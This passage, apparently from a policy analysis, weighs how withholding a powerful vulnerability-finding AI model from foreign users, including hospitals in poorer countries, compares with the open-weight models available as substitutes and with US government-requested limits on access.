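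Mythos 5 was harder to replace. On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. If the prediction was right, a foreign hospital shut out of Mythos 5 would probably have to wait at least six months for a comparable model.

Suppose the newest model can find 100 serious flaws in a foreign hospital's software, and the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can find 80 of them. Without the newest model, the hospital would miss 20 of the flaws, perhaps for half a year. A spy can download the same open-weight model, so denying him the newest one hides only those 20 flaws from him. Access to other models therefore weakens both the foreigner's complaint about being excluded and the security argument for exclusion. Even a six-month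 gap can be dangerous if a hostile government has its own model that can find the remaining 20 flaws.

A second American supplier gives foreign users little protection against a decision by the American government. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its new model while the EU was waiting for Mythos. But on 26 June OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the US government's request. Because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, exclusion may push foreign users towards Chinese open-weight models and leave Washington with less control than before.

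A large European bank can download a free substitute model, run it on its own computers and pay engineers to check the results, but a hospital in Accra with no security staff can't do much with one. Substitutes therefore do the least to make up for exclusion for people in the countries that had no place in Glasswing.
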